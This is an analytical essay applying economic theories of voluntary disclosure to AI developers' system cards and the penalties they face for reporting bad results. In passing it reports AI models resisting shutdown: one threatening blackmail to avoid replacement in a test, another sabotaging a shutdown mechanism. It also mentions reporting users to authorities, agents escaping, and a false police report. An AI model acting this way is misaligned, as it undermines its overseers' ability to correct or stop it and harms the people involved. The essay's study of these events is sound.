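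A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only that its model scores "below 30" or "above 30." Readers who believe this will estimate 15 in the first case and 65 in the second. A developer whose model really scores 30 would like readers to estimate 40, which is 25 points from either figure, so it has no reason to prefer one statement to the other. Developers with lower scores do better by saying "below 30" and those with higher scores by saying "above 30," so each tells the truth even though nobody can check it. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers learn nothing from anything it says, however vague.

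According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker and a listener who want exactly the same thing can tell each other everything, but if one gains only what the other loses, talk conveys no information. AI developers fall between these extremes, since they don't want their models to cause a disaster but do want customers to think well of them.

Developers also can't lie quite as freely as speakers in this kind of model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats unprovable talk and fully provable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, with most real communication in between. A developer that invented a test result would run a serious risk, since an employee might expose the lie. Describing a real but weak test in glowing terms would be much less risky.

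This partly defends the skeptics. Grossman assumes that buyers treat a seller who won't guarantee a claim as though the seller had said nothing. A reader who gives no weight to the word "robust" does the same, which pushes the developer to offer something it can prove. Unraveling therefore depends partly on skepticism of unprovable claims.

Skepticism of provable claims has the opposite effect, which Milgrom's paper illustrates with a small model. In one possible outcome of the sales game, the buyer decides in advance to ignore whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing course alone, because the buyer would ignore any details and the salesman offers none to consider. Critics of blanket skepticism fear a very similar outcome. Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information that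 bears on the purchase. The critics also find this behavior unreasonable, but they think real people behave this way.

A seller who can't prove quality may be able to guarantee results. A lawyer can't easily prove to a client that past defeats were somebody else's fault, but can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. Grossman showed that customers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A full warranty leaves the customer equally well off whether or not the product breaks down, so the product's quality no longer matters to them. A seller who offers less probably expects to gain from it, and can gain only at the customer's expense.

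In principle, an AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers if its safeguards failed. Such a promise would work best for small failures that are easy to observe and clearly the developer's fault, and badly for catastrophes, which could cost more than any company can pay.

### When readers can't tell what is missing

Even when firms can prove their claims, distrust of silence forces full disclosure only if three other conditions hold. Publishing must cost the firm nothing, readers must know that the evidence exists, and they must draw the right conclusion when the firm withholds it. Grossman warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and for that reason advised "extreme caution" about the paper's policy conclusion that no law needs to compel disclosure when disclosure is free.

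The condition that readers know what evidence exists is hard to meet. Milgrom pointed out that the basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." No reader of a system card can verify that, because a developer that leaves out a test may have had a bad result or may never have run it.

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer he gave is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager can therefore hide bad news by staying silent, because investors can't tell that manager from an honest one with nothing to report.

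Suppose again that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a quarter of developers have no test result to publish, for reasons unrelated to how safe their models are. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. Every developer with a score below 33 will then stay silent, because readers will rate it higher than if it published.

Silent developers fall into two groups of equal size. The first is the quarter of all developers that have no result, whose models average 50. The second is the developers that hide a score below 33. They make up a third of the three quarters that have results, which is another quarter of the total, and they average about 17. The average across all silent developers is therefore about 33. Publishing raises a developer's rating if its score is above 33, lowers it if the score is below 33, and makes no difference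 if the score is exactly 33.

In general, if a share *p* of developers have no result, developers with scores below 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*) stay silent. Because of the square root, even a small *p* lets developers hide a wide range of scores. If only 1% of developers lack a result, the others can hide scores below about 9, and if 4% do, they can hide scores below about 17. The hidden results are the worst ones, which readers most need to see. A developer can also create this doubt on purpose by not running a test, and will be tempted to if rules penalize it for what it finds.

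Outsiders can reduce the doubt by finding out which tests a developer ran, or by running tests themselves. The developer may still have reason to speak once others are supplying information about it. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that more public information can lead a firm's manager to publish more. In their model, investors have information of their own, and the manager publishes only sufficiently good news.

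Readers can also learn more by asking specific questions. Grossman observed that if only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask for them and will learn something even from a refusal. This is harder with a house, his example of a product with so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about. An AI model is similar. Critics can ask for a developer's score on a well-known test of hacking ability, but they can't ask about odd behavior that only the developer has seen. For example, nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask whether it had left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training.

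Developers can also hide unfavorable results in a long report. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman will report the most favorable ones and leave out the rest. The buyer should then assume that nothing left out is better than the weakest fact reported. Suppose a developer has run ten comparable tests but a busy reader will look at only three results, and the developer highlights scores of 95, 90 and 88. The reader should assume that the other seven scores are 88 or lower, but can't tell how much lower. This is a reasonable rule for reading the summary of a 200-page system card.

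### Readers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

Now suppose that every developer has a result, can prove it and can publish it for free, but some readers don't think about what silence means and give any silent developer the average score of 50. The remaining readers work out which developers are silent and value them correctly.

Let *n* be the share of readers who treat silence as average, and let *c* be the score below which developers stay silent. The alert readers know that silent developers score between 0 and *c*, so they value them at *c*/2. A silent developer's average rating across all readers is therefore 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*c*/2. A developer right at the cutoff must get the same rating either way, which gives

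*c* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*c*/2.

Solving this gives *c* = 100*n* / (1 + *n*). If half of readers treat silence as average, the cutoff *c* is about 33, so the worst third of developers publish nothing. The alert half of readers value these developers at about 17 and the other half value them at 50, for an average of about 33. If only a tenth of readers treat silence as average, the cutoff falls to about 9. If all readers do, it rises to 50, and the better half of developers still publish.

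In this example, the worst developers can stay silent because inattentive readers, who believe every published result, are too trusting. More suspicion would lead developers to publish more, provided readers directed it at those that published nothing.

Some real customers judge silence even more favorably than this. The user who left Anthropic over the blackmail test in effect rated an unknown product above one with a known fault. If most customers did so, reporting a fault would be against any developer's interest.

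Yudkowsky's advice to blame OpenAI for not finding or reporting results like Anthropic's fits the theory well, since it would increase the penalty for silence. It would also address the problem Dye identified, because a developer blamed for not looking can't use having nothing to report as an excuse.

### Doubting reports more than silence

The charge concerns a different mistake, in which readers doubt what a developer publishes. To test it, suppose that all readers draw the right conclusion from silence, but when a developer proves that its model scores *q*, they credit it with only (1 − *d*)*q*. The excess discount, *d*, is the part that the evidence doesn't justify, so it is zero if readers only correct for a developer's exaggeration.

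If every developer is silent, readers value each one at 50. The developer with a score of 100 has the most to gain from publishing, and it would get 100(1 − *d*). If *d* is less than one half, this is more than 50, so it publishes and unraveling begins. With a discount of 20%, for example, every developer above 62.5 gains by publishing. The remaining developers average about 31, which makes publishing worthwhile for every developer above 39, and so on down to the bottom. A modest amount of unfair doubt therefore reduces the credit good developers get but doesn't stop any of them from publishing.

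If *d* is more than one half, even the best developer gets a rating below 50 by publishing, so no developer wants to go first and universal silence becomes a stable outcome. With a discount of 90%, for example, a developer with a perfect score would lower its rating from 50 to 10 by publishing.

Full disclosure is also possible with such a large discount. If every other developer publishes, readers will assume that a lone silent developer is the worst and rate it at zero, so even a heavily discounted report is better than silence. But full disclosure can end if a few developers go silent. Suppose, again with a 90% discount, that those with scores below 5 do so, perhaps by mistake. Readers then rate silent developers at 2.5. A developer with a score of 20 gets a rating of only 2 by publishing, so it goes silent too, as does every other developer below 25. The rating for silence then rises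 to 12.5, which is more than the 10 that the best developer can get by publishing, so nobody publishes.

So the charge is right about readers who heavily discount solid evidence but rate silent developers fairly. It may not be right about every blanket skeptic, because blanket skepticism is an attitude to claims and doesn't determine how a reader rates a developer that makes none. Some blanket skeptics are just as hard on silent developers. Suppose that readers also mark down silent developers by a share *s* of their true average worth. The table shows what the best developer would get if all the others stayed silent.

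| Discount on published results (*d*) | Discount on silent developers (*s*) | Best developer publishes | Best developer stays silent | Does silence last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80 | 50 | No |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 5 | No |

In the bottom row, readers distrust every firm as much as they reasonably could, and silence still doesn't last, because cutting both ratings by the same proportion doesn't change which is higher. Silence lasts only when *d* is greater than (1 + *s*)/2, so readers have to doubt reports considerably more than they doubt silence.

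Cynicism can still discourage disclosure when it is applied equally to everyone. With no discounts, the best developer gains 50 by being the first to publish. With both discounts at 90%, it gains only 5, so even a small cost of preparing the evidence would deter it, and thorough safety tests are expensive to run and write up.

Graded skeptics encourage disclosure much more than blanket skeptics do. If a reader discounts a result by only 20% when outsiders can rerun the test, that discount is well within the range where developers publish. The same reader can judge missing results as harshly as the facts allow. The model is crude, since it gives each developer a single score and assumes that all readers apply the same discount, but it shows that readers need to be harsher about missing results than about documented ones.

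### What people do in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a two-player game to test whether real people are suspicious enough of silence. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or hide it, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

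If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would show every number from 2 to 5, and receivers who saw nothing would guess 1. If receivers instead assumed that a hidden number was average and guessed 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 would do better to hide it. The hidden numbers would then average 1.5, half the receivers' guess.

The players' behavior fell between these two cases. Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence and thought hidden numbers were higher than they were. Their guesses matched the beliefs they stated, so they don't seem to have been guessing carelessly.

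Jin and colleagues designed the game so that nearly everything favored unraveling. Senders paid no fee to show their number, receivers could be sure it was true, and everyone knew that the sender had seen it. Developers and their readers have none of these advantages, so developers should find it easier to get away with silence. The experiment is less informative about whether blanket skepticism discourages disclosure, because receivers had no reason to doubt a number they could see. It shows that people can be too trusting of silence, but not how senders would behave if receivers also refused to believe true numbers.

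Many receivers were too trusting when they lacked practice, playing without being told after each round what the hidden number had been. People who repeatedly see that the hidden number was a 1 or a 2 may learn to expect a low number when a sender stays silent.

Readers of system cards seldom get that kind of feedback. When a developer leaves out a bad result, readers usually never find out about it, so they can go on assuming for years that omissions are harmless. They learn more when outsiders supply the missing information, as researchers did when they repeated Meta's hacking tests.

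## When penalties make firms go quiet

The basic theory of unraveling assumes that publishing itself carries no penalty. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, worked out what happens when it does. Readers' distrust of silence is then no longer enough to make every firm disclose, and if the penalty is high enough, none will. This is the best theoretical support for the charge that blanket skepticism discourages disclosure, since a developer that expects abuse or lawsuits whenever it publishes faces this kind of penalty.

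### A price on publishing

In Verrecchia's model, a manager has information about the firm's value and decides whether to release it. As Zhu explains in slides on the model, the manager releases any news above a threshold and withholds the rest. Investors know that publishing is costly, so they can't tell whether a silent firm has terrible news or middling news that wasn't worth the cost of announcing.

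Suppose again that developers' safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that every developer can prove its score and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Publishing now costs a developer *c* points. Let *t* be the score below which developers stay silent. Readers value a silent developer at the average for its group, *t*/2. A developer that scores exactly *t* must do equally well either way, so

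*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

A penalty of 20 points for publishing therefore keeps the 40% of developers that score below 40 silent. Readers rate these developers at 20, which is also what a developer with a score of 40 would have left after publishing. A penalty of 50 keeps every developer silent, because even one with a perfect score would be left with 50 points after publishing, and it can get 50 by staying silent like all the others.

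The penalty also hurts developers that do publish. With a penalty of 20, a developer that scores 60 ends up with 40, although readers would have rated it 50 if nobody had published. It publishes anyway because silence would now earn it only 20.

Verrecchia also found in 1990 that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more harm (Richardson, *Discretionary Disclosure*, 2001). The case of imprecise information matters more for AI. Suppose a safety test is so unreliable that readers move only halfway from the average of 50 toward any score a developer publishes. A score of 80 then earns a rating of 65, and a perfect score earns 75. If publishing still carries a penalty of 20, every developer below 80 stays silent, twice as many as before. If readers move only 40% of the way, nobody publishes.

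Doubt and penalties therefore reinforce each other. When a test is weak, readers are right to barely change their minds, and the developer can respond by running a better one. But blanket skeptics barely change their minds even when the test is strong, so a better test doesn't help, and a fairly modest penalty for publishing is enough to keep the developer quiet.

Publishing may also harm a firm less over time, as its business secrets go out of date. Zhu connects this with research on firms that report their accounts late. An AI developer might hold back an embarrassing result until it has replaced the model, when customers no longer care and competitors have little to learn.

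### Penalties on everything and penalties on bad news

A penalty works like Verrecchia's cost only if the developer incurs it regardless of the result. Helping competitors is the clearest example. A developer that describes how it monitors its models gives its rivals useful information whether the monitoring works well or badly, and researchers at rival companies read system cards for such details. Staff time is another example, though a smaller one if the developer would have run the test anyway.

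The abuse Anthropic received over the blackmail test was different because it was a response to bad news. Suppose readers impose an extra penalty only on published scores below 50. The table compares this with a penalty on every published score.

| Size of penalty | Share silenced if every published score pays it | Share silenced if only scores below 50 pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
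| 40 | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% |

A small penalty silences the same developers whether it falls only on bad news or on every publication, because those with the worst scores go quiet first. A large penalty on every publication also silences developers with good news, which a penalty on bad news never does, however harsh. Customers' anger at bad results may therefore explain why a developer leaves them out of its system card, but not why it would stop publishing system cards.

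Penalties might explain a developer's silence if the developer had to decide whether to publish before it knew its results. In the earlier example, 30% of results were bad and each bad one brought a penalty of 8 units, so a promise to publish everything carried an expected penalty of 2.4 units per result. A developer considering that promise would treat the 2.4 units as a fixed loss. Penalties on bad news therefore discourage general promises of openness, though they don't discourage a developer from announcing a good result it already has.

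### Punishing half the story

Critics can also punish a company for publishing good news while hiding bad news, as environmental campaigners often do. At a mock awards ceremony during the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP the prize for best greenwash. BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign had promoted its investments in renewable energy without mentioning its much larger efforts to find oil. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, observe that Exxon, for years one of the loudest skeptics about climate change, attracted less attention from activists. They built a model to work out how companies respond to this kind of pressure.

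The firm in the model has two activities, and each turns out to be an environmental success or failure. Everyone knows the chance of success, *r*. The manager has probability *θ* (theta) of learning how each activity turned out, and outsiders can't tell whether the manager has learned it. Everything eventually becomes public, but until then the manager wants to keep the share price high. The manager can prove or withhold any result but can't lie about it. Investors then value the firm as accurately as they can.

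An activist investigates a firm that reports a success but says nothing about its other activity. If the firm is hiding a failure, the activist may prove it and then inflict a loss on the firm, perhaps by organizing a boycott. The activist takes no action against a firm that admits a failure or reports nothing.

This penalty makes a difference only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. A manager who knows only good news will report it, and one who knows only bad news will keep quiet. A manager who knows of one of each can report both, only the success, or nothing. Without the penalty, that manager always reports only the success.

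Now suppose the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. Reporting only the success no longer pays, so the manager has to choose between telling everything and telling nothing. If the manager reports both results, investors count one success. Suppose investors expect this, but the manager reports nothing. They then conclude that the manager doesn't know of any success. For each activity, they put the chance that it is a success the manager hasn't heard about at

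*r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*).

When this is more than one half, investors expect a silent firm to have more than one success across its two activities, so a firm with a mixed record does better by staying silent than by reporting fully. Rearranging the inequality shows that such a firm discloses nothing if *r* is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*) and everything if *r* is smaller.

Suppose a firm's activities succeed 80% of the time. If its manager learns only half of the results, the threshold is 67%, so the firm keeps quiet about a mixed record. Investors allow for the chance that it is hiding one but still credit it with about 1.27 successes, while an honest report would have earned it credit for one. If the manager learns 90% of the results, the threshold rises to 91% and the firm reports both its success and its failure. Investors would credit a silent firm with only 0.57 successes, because they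 would suspect it had only failures to report.

A milder penalty produces a more complicated pattern. Suppose the manager learns half of the results and the expected penalty is 30% of the difference between a success and a failure. Firms with less than a 30% chance of success report everything. Those with a chance between about 46% and 82% still report only the success and risk getting caught, and those above about 92% report nothing. Firms between these ranges sometimes act like those in the range below and sometimes like those in the range above.

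In Lyon and Maxwell's model, harsher punishment always reduces greenwashing, but it can increase or reduce the amount the public learns. A firm with a poor reputation discloses more, because it gains a lot by proving a success and loses little by admitting a failure that everyone expected. A firm with a good reputation gains little from reporting a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it may, in their words, "clam up." They advise activists to target firms that probably have a bad record and know it.

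If AI developers behave like these firms, punishing selective disclosure is most likely to silence a developer with a good reputation for safety and incomplete knowledge of its own models. Thorough testing makes its silence look worse, which helps readers but gives the developer a reason not to test. Lyon and Maxwell found the same problem with environmental management systems, which help a company measure its own pollution. The firm in their model gains nothing by adopting one. They cite research by Magali Delmas from 2000, which found that many American firms avoided one such system, ISO 14001, to limit public access to internal information.

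The model poorly describes what happened to Anthropic over Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the bad result along with the good ones, and the activist in the model would have left it alone. Lyon and Maxwell's warning therefore applies to critics who attack a developer for what it left out of a system card. Silence is attractive in the model only because the activist never investigates silent firms, so those critics have a simple remedy, which is to investigate silent firms just as hard. Suppose the activist did so, with an expected penalty equal to the difference in value between a success and a failure. The firm that succeeds 80% of the time could then get at most 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 successes' worth of credit from hiding a failure by staying silent, so it would do better to report both results and get credit for one success.

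### Companies that hide their good deeds

Some companies keep quiet about environmental work that reflects well on them, which researchers call greenhushing. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies that had earned an environmental certification and withheld the fact to avoid charges of hypocrisy. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2005 study by John Peloza in which many managers in charge of social responsibility said in interviews that they made little or no attempt to promote their work, because people might see it as self-serving.

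This is good evidence for one part of the charge, because these companies withheld good news that an outside body had certified. They seem to have feared that claiming virtue would draw attention to their faults. An AI developer could have the same fear about advertising its safety work. But a certificate is a small thing to keep quiet about, and the companies had still done the work to earn it. The study can't show that fear of looking hypocritical would lead a developer to stop testing its models or to hide dangerous results.

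Other evidence suggests that scrutiny leads companies to disclose more. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the accident, but Dennis Patten found that the other major oil companies also disclosed more, and that on average the companies doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. Craig Deegan and colleagues found a similar pattern after five other environmental incidents. Lyon and Maxwell, who describe both studies, think activists were watching the whole industry more closely and that companies with serious environmental risks responded by disclosing more.

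Erin Reid and Michael Toffel found a similar result in 2009 with the Carbon Disclosure Project, in which investors press companies to reveal their carbon emissions. Shareholder resolutions made companies more likely to take part, especially in industries such as oil and electricity. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) reports that scrutiny from civil society was also one of the main influences on whether companies disclosed selectively, meaning that they reported many trivial environmental measures and left out the important ones.

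A longer annual report isn't necessarily more candid. Lyon and Maxwell describe a US government program that let electric utilities voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A utility could report on individual projects and leave out its total. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the program cut their emissions. A reader who trusted the utilities that disclosed would have picked the wrong ones. Researchers could discover this only because they had independent figures for total emissions, and nobody has such a figure for the safety of an AI model.

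### What lawsuits do to disclosure

Lawsuits are the best-studied penalty on what companies publish, and they can lead a company to disclose more or less. Robinson, Skinner and Wang explain that managers say less if they fear being sued over a statement that later proves wrong. Fear of being sued for hiding bad news makes them say more. Researchers have found both effects in different circumstances.

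Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or publish earnings forecasts. The forecasts they did publish covered shorter periods, gave fewer numbers and used wider ranges, and investors were more surprised by the actual earnings. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so managers hadn't become worse at forecasting. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that lawsuits encourage companies to avoid statements they might later have to answer for.

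The study mostly counted forecasts without separating good news from bad, so its support for the charge is weaker than it looks. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, pointed out that managers treat good and bad news differently when they are trying to avoid lawsuits.

Researchers later examined 654 lawsuits over earnings news, filed from 2001 to 2015, and compared each sued company with a similar one that was not sued. The sued companies again published fewer forecasts overall. They cut back on good news and on confirming what investors already expected, but they published more bad news and published it earlier. Some companies that had never given forecasts began to do so. The increase in warnings was concentrated among companies whose lawsuits had attracted the most press coverage. If bad publicity taught managers to hide problems,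 one would expect the opposite.

The shareholders' complaints help explain this. In 280 of the suits, they said that managers had given no warning of the bad news, and in the other 374 that the warnings had been inadequate. A manager who has just been through such a suit has learned that silence about bad news is dangerous. Announcing good news matters less, because if investors think a company would warn them of trouble, they can take its silence as a good sign.

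The users who abandoned Anthropic over the blackmail test gave companies the opposite incentive, because they punished the company that had warned them. The lawsuit studies are therefore poor evidence that punishment in general makes companies hide bad news. They suggest that companies change the specific behavior they are punished for, and AI developers might do the same.

Managers may also worry that talking more will hurt them in court. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports that companies facing securities fraud suits were more likely to do badly if they had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls. A lawyer at an AI company might conclude that a long system card adds legal risk. But the companies with the worst news may have had the most to explain and the weakest defenses, so the study doesn't show that talking less would have helped them.

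### When the threat recedes

If legal threats discourage disclosure, removing them should increase it. The US Congress tested this in 1995 when it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The act's safe harbor protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, for example if the forecasts came with suitable warnings.

At first the law seemed to have had little effect. Staff at the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, reported that companies had been reluctant to publish many more forecasts than before, though the staff thought it was too soon for firm conclusions. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found a clearer effect among 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, more of them published forecasts of their earnings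 or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. According to a Newswise press release, an earlier version of the study covered 1,178 forecasts and compared 1994 with 1996, the years before and after the law passed.

Disclosure may have risen between 1994 and 1996 for other reasons, such as technology companies having more good news to forecast. Johnson and colleagues therefore estimated each company's risk of a lawsuit and found that disclosure had risen most at the companies with the highest risk, as one would expect if the law was responsible. The forecasts were also about as accurate as before, so companies don't seem to have used their new protection to mislead investors.

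*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* supports this with a better design. It examines US state laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. States passed these laws at different times, so the study could compare companies that had gained protection with those that hadn't yet. Protected companies published more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports with the SEC and wrote longer discussions of their results. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of such suits.

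These two studies are better evidence for the charge than the studies of sued companies. They show that companies will publish more when openness is less risky, and proposals to protect people who report AI incidents rest on similar reasoning. But the finding about accuracy may not carry over to AI. A company that forecasts its profits has to publish the real figure within months, and investors will notice if the forecast was far off. A developer that calls its safeguards robust may never face such a test, so legal protection could encourage more claims without making them more reliable. Protection seems safest for admissions, which readers have less reason to doubt.

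### Recalls and share prices

A product recall is a more drastic way to admit a fault, and researchers can measure investors' reaction to it directly. In 2009, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu published a study comparing proactive and more passive recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. Share prices fell further after the proactive recalls. The researchers argued that investors took a proactive recall as a sign that the problem was serious and would be expensive for the company.

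Companies that act early seem to do better than those that wait. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and tracked the manufacturers' shares over the short and long term. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, shareholders did best in the long run when the company started the recall voluntarily and worked to put things right afterward. In China, too, share prices fell further when the company had been passive.

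These findings weaken the charge only a little. Companies choose how to handle a recall, and those that act voluntarily may be better run in other ways that raise their share price. A recall also differs from an admission in a system card because the company has to repair or replace the product, so investors can see that it is addressing the fault. Anthropic, by contrast, reported the blackmail result while releasing the model.

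### Getting the bad news out first

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before the opposing lawyer can, a tactic called stealing thunder. They hope jurors will trust them more for volunteering the fact and take it less seriously. A developer can hope for the same from its readers. If the tactic works, Anthropic was better off reporting the blackmail result itself than having a journalist discover it.

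If critics persuade readers that every alarming system card is a marketing stunt, developers lose the credit they might otherwise get for candor. This supports the charge that blanket skepticism discourages disclosure.

Stealing thunder also makes sense only if somebody else is likely to reveal the bad news, and a developer may think nobody will find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 8 units by reporting a fault and 12 if someone else exposed it. Reporting is then better only if the chance of exposure is more than two thirds. If the developer would lose 40 units from exposure, a chance of just over 20% is enough.

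The chance of exposure depends on the kind of fault. Outsiders can test a released model, so a developer has good reason to report the model's odd behavior before they do. But fear of exposure gave Anthropic little reason to admit that it had left out a dataset, because outsiders can't easily discover what went wrong during training.

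## What AI developers have paid for reporting bad news

A loss counts as a disclosure penalty only if the company could have avoided it by keeping quiet. Anthropic has published some of the most alarming results about its own models. Users abused it over the Claude Opus 4 tests in May 2025, the US government tried to cut it off from federal business in February 2026, and in November advocacy groups quoted its warnings in a lawsuit against it. Most of these losses had causes other than disclosure.

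### Blackmail and whistleblowing

The system card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, but public attention focused on two tests. In the first, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails, from which it learned that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. In the second, the model reported to the authorities that people were using it unethically.

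According to Goldman, news outlets ran headlines that the model "will scheme" and had the "ability to deceive." Anthropic had released it with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, but some people did not find this reassuring enough. Much of the anger on social media was about the whistleblowing, which users called "ratting," and some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company.

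The backlash over the police-reporting test was mostly about the model's behavior. A customer whose software might report them to the police has a sensible reason to look elsewhere, and would be angrier to learn this only after being reported. The backlash over the blackmail result was closer to a pure penalty for disclosure. Anthropic's later study found the same behavior in all 16 models it tested, so Anthropic drew extra blame in May because it had tested for the behavior and published first.

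A rival that kept quiet could still have faced bad press. OpenAI had not published an alarming story about its own model, and had just launched a website explaining how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. That weekend Palisade Research, an outside group, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

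Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said that the people who need this information are those who, like him, try to keep track of the technology, and that they are a small minority. This helps explain why the backlash was so lopsided. The readers who gain most from a candid system card account for a tiny part of a developer's sales, and many more people, including many customers, see only the headline.

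Anthropic hoped to change this by getting its rivals to publish too. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted to put pressure on every developer and start a "race to the top." If its rivals do publish, the penalty for publishing also shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers' models have the same fault and that a tenth of customers would leave a developer over it. A developer that publishes alone loses those customers to the other three. If all four publish, customers gain nothing by switching, and most will stay.

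### System cards as evidence

Lawyers have begun to use system cards against the companies that write them. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI after their child died by suicide following months of heavy ChatGPT use. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, the parents cite OpenAI's documentation to argue that the company knew of the danger, while OpenAI cites the same material to show that it tested ChatGPT in a structured way and put safeguards in place. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was still in pretrial proceedings when the article came out.

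The parents are suing over a death, and they could have sued even if OpenAI had never published a system card. They later added the claim that OpenAI had deliberately removed a "suicide guardrail" from ChatGPT, which also concerns what the company did. The card matters because people who accuse a company of failing to warn them generally have to show that it knew or should have known of the risk, and a published description of the risk makes it much easier to show that the company knew.

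Business Law Today advises companies to record how they assessed each weakness they disclose and what they did about it. The other side in a lawsuit can easily build a case against a company that described a hazard and then did nothing. The article suggests that companies may face the most legal danger when they fail to act on a risk, rather than when they identify one. A developer that publishes a fault and fixes it can show a jury that it did both.

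A developer that knows about a fault and leaves it out of the card may end up worse off than if it had disclosed it. Discovery in American lawsuits lets each side demand the other's relevant documents, so the plaintiffs' lawyers can compare the card with internal test results, safety logs and messages between engineers. A gap between them will be central to the case. Silence best protects a developer that never ran the test, though a court may still decide that it should have known about the fault. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a developer a stronger reason to avoid looking for faults than to hide the ones it has found.

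Leaving out bad news also carries legal risk because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat misleading claims about an AI product as deceptive. California's SB 53 adds civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that fills its model card with reassurance is more exposed to such charges than one that describes the model's weaknesses accurately.

Candor can also create trouble for a developer's customers. In April 2026 OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model scored slightly lower than the previous one on tests using images. The tests measured how well the model avoided producing forbidden content in four categories, including self-harm. OpenAI called the differences minor and not statistically significant. Business Law Today imagines a company that builds a companion app on this model. If the app harmed somebody, a lawyer could argue that the company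 should have known from the card that the model was a poor choice.

Reporting bad news in a system card could make a cautious customer prefer a supplier with a vaguer card. It could also help OpenAI by letting the company say it had warned the customer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the customer's lawyers or its engineers choose the model.

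### Warnings quoted back at the companies

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to block their development of AI models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups' central allegation is that the companies knowingly created a technology that could be catastrophic. The companies' own warnings help the groups argue that the companies knew of the danger.

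The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, an attempt by AI agents to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity."

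They also use a document that Anthropic filed on November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. The warning appeared in the lawsuit two days later.

The groups suing the companies accept all of these warnings. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, adding that independent experts agree. This weakens the charge that skepticism causes developers to be punished for reporting bad news, because the groups would have had less reason to sue if they had dismissed the warnings as marketing. Greater trust in developers' warnings would bring more lawsuits of this kind.

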